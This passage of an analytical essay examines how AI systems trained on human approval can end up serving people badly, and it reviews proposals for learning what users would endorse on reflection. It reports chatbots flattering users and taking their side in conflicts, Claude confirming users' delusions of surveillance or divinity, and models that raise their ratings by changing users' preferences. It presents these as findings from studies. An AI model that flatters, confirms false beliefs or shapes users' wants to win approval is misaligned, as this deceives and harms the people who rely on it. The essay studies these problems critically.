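Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores the honest answer about the restaurant 1 point higher than the flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.85 points higher. If the main signal has 60 percent of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.6 − 0.34 = 0.26. If the main signal's weight falls to 40 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.51 − 0.4 = 0.11. The model then learns to flatter, even though each signal's scores are the same as before.

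Before the release, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that what users approve of can differ from what meets the company's own standards. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up button, since OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't show that the users who liked the update were mistaken. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This suggests that people might have liked the model less over time, but OpenAI reported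 no figures on whether the same users changed their minds.

Some people may want a flattering chatbot. OpenAI noted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. If one user enjoys praise and another finds it insulting, both may be right about what is good for them.

### Advice that takes your side

How flattery affects people is a separate question from whether they like it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users said they had done or were thinking of doing. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in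 the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being someone the forum had condemned and read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

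The table shows how much difference the sycophantic replies made on seven-point scales. "Repair" means willingness to apologize, to improve the situation or to change one's own behavior.

| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies said to come from a person or an AI system | +1.53 | −1.03 |
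| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

These differences don't show how much flattery alone affected people, because the comparison group received criticism. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the instructions for the live chat. One chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers had no neutral group, partly because they found that people often took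 neutral replies as approval.

The experiments with imagined conflicts provide some evidence that flattery led people into error, if the forum judged those conflicts correctly. The live chat provides no such evidence, because nobody had judged the participants' real conflicts, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones. The chatbot may have supported some people who were in the right, and some of the people it criticized may have apologized when they had done nothing wrong.

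The results also do not show that anyone became worse off. A person who refuses to apologize may behave badly without harming herself. If she wants to keep her friend and her refusal ends the friendship, she was wrong about how to get what she wanted. But the experiments measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their friendships.

People's error is clearest in how they described the advice. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot objective, fair or honest. In the earlier version, the researchers report that they did so about as often as participants who had talked to the critical chatbot. Both groups were wrong, because each chatbot had instructions to reach its verdict whatever they said. Someone who wanted an independent opinion, and rated the chatbot highly because she thought she had got one, resembles the deceived businessman. Her rating shows that she believes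 she got what she wanted.

Someone who only wanted support got it, and learning about the instructions might not change her rating. The researchers could distinguish her from people who wanted something more by asking participants to rate the chatbot again after hearing how it worked. They told participants in the live chat about the instructions only after collecting the ratings.

Telling people less than this doesn't seem to help. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, some participants heard that a person had written the reply, and others heard that an AI system had. Those who believed an AI system had written it thought less of it, but it influenced them just as much. So a person can meet the information condition about where her advice comes from and still not realize that the adviser would have agreed with her whatever she had done.

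### Approval at the time and regret afterward

Experiments can measure approval within minutes, but people often act on advice later. Sharma and colleagues searched real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for evidence of what happens when they do. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. The definition resembles Sumner's two conditions but also covers actions.

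Since the researchers couldn't observe people's values directly, they mostly looked for conversations with the potential to disempower someone. They used another version of Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them themselves. On a smaller set that humans also rated, over 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one step of the human ratings on a four-step scale.

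About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgments, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Moderate or severe cases were much more common when people asked about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent of conversations. Typically, the user in these cases asked what to say to a romantic partner, received a complete message, sent it, and came back for the next one.

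Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the risk was to their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. Approval fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgments that were not their own. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude said they regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

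The study compared different conversations and didn't follow anyone from approval to regret, so it doesn't show that people approve of advice and later learn that it was bad. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, and people who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The people who click the buttons may not be typical users either.

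Regret is ambiguous. Suppose a woman sends her former partner a message that Claude wrote, and he blocks her. She says the message wasn't her. If it expressed a coldness she never felt, she was wrong to think it spoke for her. But she may have meant every word and regret only that it failed. If he had come back, she might have called it the best message she ever sent. Another user said she should have listened to her own intuition. This is somewhat better evidence because it suggests she had doubts at the time, although knowing how things turned out can also make people remember doubts they never had.

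The regret therefore shows that her approval at the time conflicts with her later judgment. To show that the approval was the mistake, we need further evidence, such as evidence that she had a false belief about what the message said or how he would react, or that she already wanted to write it herself.

Wanting help is not by itself a sign that anything is wrong. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect a robust human desire to defer to others. Anthropic's summary of the study stresses that Claude did not push these users in a particular direction. The users asked what to do, and Claude told them instead of helping them decide. Someone who knows what she wants to say but finds difficult messages exhausting to write may be better off with a good draft.

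Training on human preferences also doesn't have to reproduce the bias in the thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to produce them. Claude then gave 32 answers to each, and a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers scored them. Selecting the highest-scoring answers didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. The prompts were artificial, and Claude also judged the answers, but the result suggests that a preference model can avoid a strong bias toward disempowering answers without doing much to prevent them.

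### Chatbots that confirm delusions

Only users with false beliefs kept giving high approval after they seemed to have acted on those beliefs. Sharma and colleagues describe one group of conversations in which people suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In another group, people said they were prophets or gods, and Claude agreed.

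Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. Most commonly, a user proposed something, Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement. Most of these conversations became more extreme over time. In about 50 cases, users seemed to have adopted such beliefs and then did things like ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

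Severe cases, at 0.076 percent of conversations, would be easy to overlook in a small test. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases in that time.

These figures don't show how often chatbots cause delusions. A man who already believes that a newsreader loves him may seek out a chatbot because his sister won't listen any more, and he might have become more convinced even without it. The researchers saw single conversations, so they couldn't know what people believed before or how they fared later. The system that classified the conversations also couldn't check every claim, and some claims that may sound delusional, such as that a former husband is following someone, are true.

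When the belief is false, however, the user's approval is plainly unreliable. Some of these users asked Claude, "am I crazy?" Taken at face value, a person who asks this wants to know whether her suspicions are true. If Claude wrongly confirms them, she gives a thumbs-up because she mistakenly thinks she got what she asked for. As with the deceived businessman, whether the answer still benefits her in itself depends on whether a person benefits just from believing she has what she wants.

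The question may also be a request for reassurance. A frightened woman can want both the truth and someone to agree with her, but she can't express both with a single click. Her rating is evidence of her wish for agreement and almost no evidence of her wish for the truth.

### What people click on and what they ask for

A similar conflict can arise without any false belief. Suppose a man asks a social media service to show him fewer political arguments and then spends most of his time reading the ones that remain. If the service learns from his clicks, it will show him more of these arguments despite his request.

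His clicks show that he is disposed to read the arguments, but they may not appeal to him, just as a smoker may keep smoking without enjoying it. His request isn't decisive either. He may have made it because he thinks a sensible person would, even though he enjoys a good argument and it does him no harm. If we call his clicks a mistake just because he asked for something else, we assume that considered statements have authority over habits.

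Letting him try each version for a month would provide better evidence. If he enjoys the quieter one more while using it, and chooses to keep it when he could have either, his request, experience and later choice all agree. If he asks for the arguments back, he may have been wrong about himself when he made the original request, or he may have given in to the same habit again.

### Preferences that a system can change

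A month with either version might also change what the man wants. If a system learns from people's approval and can affect what they approve of, it can earn a higher score by changing their tastes as well as by satisfying them. Armstrong and Mindermann's model of a system that replaces a person's wants was an extreme case, but a chatbot could change someone's wants to a lesser degree just by being pleasant to talk to.

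*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces the single fixed reward function in standard models of AI decision-making with a family of reward functions, *R*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the person's current preferences. These preferences can change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. The same event can therefore have different values under different reward functions.

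Suppose a woman values an evening with her friends at 6 and an evening with an AI companion at 4. After months of flattery from the companion, she values her friends at 3 and the companion at 9. Without the flattery, she would have kept seeing her friends and rating her evenings 6. Now she stays in with the companion and rates them 9. Each evening in is 6 better than seeing her friends by her new preferences, but 2 worse by her old ones.

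A system that maximizes her ratings would bring about this change. Judging her evenings by her original preferences would avoid this, but it would also count against changes that most people welcome. A man who now values opera at 1 and television at 5 might come to value opera at 8 after a few performances. By his original preferences, every evening at the opera is a loss, so a system that followed them would never suggest it. Requiring opera to be the better choice by both his old and new preferences would also exclude it.

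The paper compares eight natural ways to define what such a system should aim for, and argues that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. It also argues that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence when people's preferences can change. These results are about a formal model and don't show that any existing chatbot has changed its users' preferences this way. Sharma and colleagues did find that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in their feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether users had changed or different users were leaving feedback.

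The theories of well-being disagree about the woman much as they did about the man whose drinking water gave him a passion for television. An objectivist can say she has lost friendship, whereas the opera lover has gained an experience of beauty. The simple desire theory implies that the companion has made her better off if she now gets more of what she wants. We can't tell from ratings which theory is right, because the opera and the companion both get low ratings at first and high ones later.

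## Proposals for learning what people would endorse on reflection

If a person's ratings can mislead both before and after a system has influenced her, the system could instead try to work out what she would endorse on reflection. Some proposals for doing this would correct people's beliefs, some would examine their values, and some would stop treating preferences as the target.

### Extrapolating or repairing what people want

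The most ambitious proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", from 2004. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky imagined a very capable AI system that extends this reasoning to everyone. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those predictions agreed.

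He named three things that make such a prediction less useful. "Spread" is uncertainty about what the person would want, "muddle" is conflict among her wants, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted want to her present self. Fred's case has almost none of these, because he would change his mind as soon as he looked in the boxes. The case of Carlsmith's altruist, who can't decide whether to read the novel, has a lot of all three.

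The proposal applies the informed-endorsement view to all of humanity, and Carlsmith's doubts about choosing a procedure apply to it too. Nobody has tested it, because nobody can build such a system. Requiring agreement helps to stop the system from imposing one person's wishes on everyone else, but it is a poor guide to what is good for that person, who may want something that hardly anyone else would, such as to count blades of grass.

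Stuart Armstrong's suggestion is more modest. He treats a preference as part of a small, incomplete mental model of the world, which can contain errors. Suppose a believer longs to sing God's praises in heaven, but there is no God. Her longing probably has several parts: she thinks humility is good, enjoys the ecstasy of worship, values holiness, and feels grateful. The first two don't depend on God's existence, so a system could keep them. Her gratitude may be part of a more general gratitude toward parents and teachers, which the system could also keep. But if she is grateful only to God, Armstrong would have the system delete her gratitude as an error.

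He also finds a mistake in her picture of herself in heaven, because anyone who could happily sing praises forever would have lost most of her sense of humor, her interests and her tastes.

This approach works well for the woman who treasures a stranger's medal. She may want to honor her grandfather, feel close to her family and wear something handsome. The medal satisfies only the last, but one of her grandfather's letters might satisfy the other two. But someone has to decide what the parts are, and the believer may never have asked herself whether her gratitude is general. The method also corrects only factual errors, so it may not remove the guilty man's wish to suffer if he remembers accurately what he did.

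### Asking after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback on a chatbot's advice after people have seen its consequences. An immediate rating depends on what the person expects to happen, and the advice itself may have raised those expectations. A shopper who believes an exaggerated description of a television, for example, is satisfied until she gets it home. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings can therefore earn a higher score by making people too hopeful.

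Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences of a user's decision, because waiting for the real ones would be slow and could harm people. After the user decides, a language model predicts the outcome, and whoever gives the feedback sees this prediction first. The prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user about the product, so exaggerating doesn't improve the feedback the chatbot gets.

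The researchers tested the method with 200 people, who shopped for products whose features they couldn't see. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and questioned one of two chatbots. An unsuitable purchase scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. The score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $800 when a $600 product would have been enough scored 0.75.

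Right after the conversation, the two groups gave almost the same ratings, averaging 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on feedback after simulated consequences. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average rating for the first chatbot fell to 2.65, while the second chatbot's was 3.71. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers returned the product, was 64 percent with the first chatbot and 23 percent with the second. The average purchase scores were −0.16 and 0.43, respectively.

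This is good evidence that immediate approval can hide a mistake about means. It doesn't test for mistakes about ends, because the researchers told participants what to want. The feedback used in training also came from a language model playing the customer. On a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the method reduced a model's score only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

The method assumes that a person's informed judgment of an outcome is better evidence than her expectations. Most theories of well-being are compatible with this assumption, but they differ on how much she should find out before judging. Liang and colleagues tried one version in which the rater receives limited information, as a real customer would, and another in which the rater learns everything. The deceived businessman would approve of advice that kept him happily ignorant if he had limited information,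 but he might not if he learned everything. Heathwood's later theory supports the first version, because it implies that the businessman's belief that his family loves him is enough. The simple desire theory supports the second.

### Asking about values

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, a woman choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want one that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Under this definition, only the second criterion is a value.

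To find these criteria, they had a chatbot based on GPT-4 interview people about how an AI system should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If participants replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired. It then wrote each participant a "values card" listing what they paid attention to, which they could edit until satisfied.

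Participants next read stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. "Wiser" here means that the person no longer needs the old value in that situation, because the new one clarifies what was important about it or balances it with other values. Where most participants agreed, the researchers recorded a link from one value to the other. They called the resulting network a moral graph and ranked the values by following its links. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, both judgments count in favor of D.

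A trial with 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. The median participant took 15 minutes. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and about the same proportion thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. In the abortion case, a value from a woman who had considered having an abortion rose to the top as more people took part, although nobody had designated her an expert.

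These figures show that people liked the process, but not that they would still hold the winning values after longer reflection. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method susceptible to the model's biases. A harder test would give other participants an equally persuasive story in which the same person makes the opposite change. If they also thought she had become wiser, the judgments would depend more on how the stories were written than on the values themselves.

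The method is closest to the theory that a person's considered judgments determine what is good for her, except that the highest-ranked values depend on other people's judgments. Most participants might think independence wiser than devotion to a husband, but a subjectivist would still ask whether the cheerful wife agrees.

Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) describes a later proposal by Edelman and other colleagues to use "thick" values, which come with a justification for treating them as norms. A bare preference has no such justification and may result from manipulation or addiction. Requiring a justification would give a system some reason to distrust a woman's new preference for her AI companion over her friends, but only if the system had a standard for good justifications. An objectivist can supply such a standard more easily than a subjectivist can.

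Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argue that when governments try to make people better off, they should go by what those people value as good for their own lives, rather than by all of their preferences. This excludes passing wants and wants that have little to do with the person's own well-being, such as the donor's wish to give his brother a kidney. Their reasons are partly practical and partly about respect, so an objectivist can accept the policy without accepting subjectivism.

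The proposal handles the guilty man unusually well. He wants a miserable job because he thinks it will be bad for him, so a government that served what he sees as good for him would have no reason to find him one. The proposal helps the cheerful wife less, because she sees her devotion as good for her. An AI assistant may also know far more about her than a government knows about its citizens. That would weaken the practical reasons for deferring to her judgment, but not the reasons based on respect.

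### Norms for an assistant

A good accountant follows her profession's norms about when to take a client's instructions and when to object, rather than trying to satisfy the client's every preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should likewise follow norms suited to their roles. Everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these norms. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

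Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning from preferences can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort. But people construct their preferences from reasons and values and later revise them, so an assistant that helps someone for years has no fixed set of preferences to satisfy. It may also have an incentive to influence what that person asks for. Suppose it earns 9 points for telling a joke and 5 for helping with a tax form. If it tries to maximize its total, it gains by persuading the person to ask for jokes. The researchers suggest designing systems that have no preference between contexts, such as a request for a joke and a request for tax help, but they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

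They offer this as a research agenda rather than a tested method. Its advantage is that people who disagree about well-being might still agree on how an assistant should behave. When the guilty man asks for help finding a dreadful job, for instance, they might agree that the assistant should voice concern and then let him decide. But some would want it to refuse, probably citing his well-being.

AI companies have already written norms of this kind. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and Carlsmith helped write, says Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing and respect their right to make decisions within their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude should say so and then fix it the user's way.

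Anthropic writes that acceptable forms of reliance "are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who asks for code may not want to learn programming. It is different if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide that support while showing that it cares about her having other sources of it.

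The appeal to reflection suggests an informed-endorsement view. But Anthropic also tells Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being good for someone, such as that flattery and isolation are corrosive and moralizing is disrespectful. An objectivist could accept that advice regardless of what the user would endorse. The two standards could conflict if a man thinks hard about whose company he wants and prefers Claude's to anyone else's.

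In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI aimed to "maximize users’ autonomy" where this was safe and feasible. It revised the document in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

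Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. A model comparing job offers for someone may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her this assumption and lets her correct it. But it should not adopt a slant just because it thinks she wants to hear it. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should also check with a person when it expects that she might not endorse her request on reflection. This lets her decide, so the model doesn't have to rely on its prediction. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

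OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance covers signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal. It doesn't mention what the user would endorse. OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards, according to internal evaluations and reviews by clinicians. These figures measure how well the model followed the company's standards, not whether users were better off.

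### The four test cases

The table shows what each proposal would probably imply for the four test cases.

| Proposal | Man at the polluted river | Deceived businessman | Guilty man in a miserable job | Woman who refuses the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | He would not want to drink | He would probably want real love, not the pretense | Depends on whether his guilt survives reflection | Her informed self might want her not to know |
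| Repairing partial models | Keep the thirst and correct the belief about the water | Keep the wish for love and correct the belief that he has it | No error if he remembers his past accurately | No error if she knows her risk |
| Feedback after consequences | He rates the drink badly once he is ill | Depends on whether he learns what was hidden | He may approve, because he is as miserable as he hoped | Showing her the real outcome defeats her purpose |
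| Moral graph | Little help, because the mistake is factual | Little help, because the mistake is factual | Making amends may seem wiser than suffering | Depends on how people rank knowledge and peace of mind |
| What people see as good for them | Supports a warning, because he values his health | Supports honesty if he values more than feeling loved | Gives no reason to help him suffer | Supports her refusal if peace of mind matters to her |
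| Norms for an assistant | Warn him | Depends on what the norms say about unwelcome news | Voice concern and leave the decision to him | Do not tell her |

Five of the six proposals can justify a warning at the river. The moral graph may not, because it is not designed to correct factual mistakes. The six differ most over the businessman and the guilty man, for the same reasons that the theories of well-being do.

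### Serving a delusion or overruling a choice

A system that helps people can make two opposite errors. It can help someone act on a delusion, for example by polishing the evening letters of the man who thinks a newsreader loves him. Or it can overrule a considered choice, for example by refusing to help the kidney donor book his operation because losing a kidney is bad for him. Three simple policies might seem to avoid both errors: telling people the truth, asking them again, and keeping their choices reversible.

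Telling the truth is enough for the man at the river and for the smoker who underestimates his risk, and it doesn't overrule either of them. But the newsreader's admirer won't believe the truth, so the system still has to decide whether to help with his letter. It can refuse for the newsreader's sake, without claiming to know what is good for the admirer. The guilty man already has his facts right, so telling him the truth doesn't change his mind. The system may also be wrong about the facts, for example if it told a woman that her former husband wasn't following her when he was.

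Asking people whether they are sure catches some mistakes but can also lead people to abandon good decisions. Suppose 1,000 people make drastic requests, and 100 of them are making a mistake that they would recognize on reflection. Suppose also that when the system asks whether they are sure, 80 percent of the mistaken people and 5 percent of the others change their minds. Asking then prevents 80 mistakes and overturns 45 considered choices. If only 20 of the 1,000 were mistaken, it would prevent 16 mistakes and overturn 49 considered choices.

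The wording matters too, as it did when the doctor described Thomas's operation. Someone who has to answer the same question five times may also give in just to end the conversation. Her answer is better evidence of what she would endorse on reflection if it stays the same when the system presents the facts differently, or when she returns to the question on another day.

Keeping choices reversible limits the damage from both errors. A doctor who wants to give up medicine to keep bees could first take a year's leave. But some choices, like donating a kidney, can't be reversed. Others can be, but the person may no longer want to reconsider them. The woman with the AI companion could call her friends any evening, but she no longer wants to. It might help if she had set a date in advance to review the arrangement and asked a friend to be there.

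None of these policies changes much for the cheerful wife. She knows the truth, gives the same answer each time, and could leave if she wanted to. An objectivist may think a system that helps her serve her husband is helping her live badly. But the system has no further check to run, so its designers have to decide whether the choice is hers.

### When the question gives away the answer

Telling the truth doesn't help with the woman who refuses the medical test, because she has chosen not to hear it. Leaving her alone is the more reversible choice, since she can take the test next year but can't unlearn the result. Asking her again could also do harm, because she may infer from the question what she didn't want to know.

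Suppose an AI health assistant reads a woman's genome for another purpose and can see whether she carries the gene for Huntington's disease. It asks 90 percent of carriers whether they want to know about a finding, but only 10 percent of other people. If her risk was 50 percent before and the assistant asks her, it rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent. She can still say no, but she has already learned most of what she wanted to avoid. If the assistant doesn't ask, her risk falls to 10 percent by the same reasoning, so she also learns something from not being asked.

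The question reveals nothing only if the assistant is equally likely to ask it whatever the result is. It could ask everyone before reading the genome, much as James Watson said in advance which gene he did not want to hear about. Afterward, it would have to behave the same way toward carriers and noncarriers. If it passed on only good news, carriers could infer their result from its silence. Suggesting long-term care insurance only to carriers would also reveal the result. And if she asked whether it had seen anything worrying, it could avoid both lying and telling her only by having a rule never to answer that question for anyone. It would be safer not to look at that gene at all.

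The assistant could still help her reflect by describing life after a good result and life after a bad one, and asking whether she would be glad to have known in each case. She might predict her own reactions badly, but she would learn nothing about her own genes, since the assistant would describe both to everyone. If doctors found a treatment, it could tell everyone with a family history of the disease, whether or not they carried the gene, and she could then reconsider.

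These precautions rely on knowing in advance what the person might not want to learn. In the businessman's case, nobody would think to ask about it specifically. An assistant that handles his email could ask a general question when he first sets it up, such as whether he wants to hear about anything troubling it finds about people close to him. He might say no, thinking of something minor like an unkind joke about his cooking. If the assistant later came across his wife's hotel bookings, it would have good reason to doubt that his answer covered them, but it couldn't ask him to be more specific without making him suspect there was something to find.
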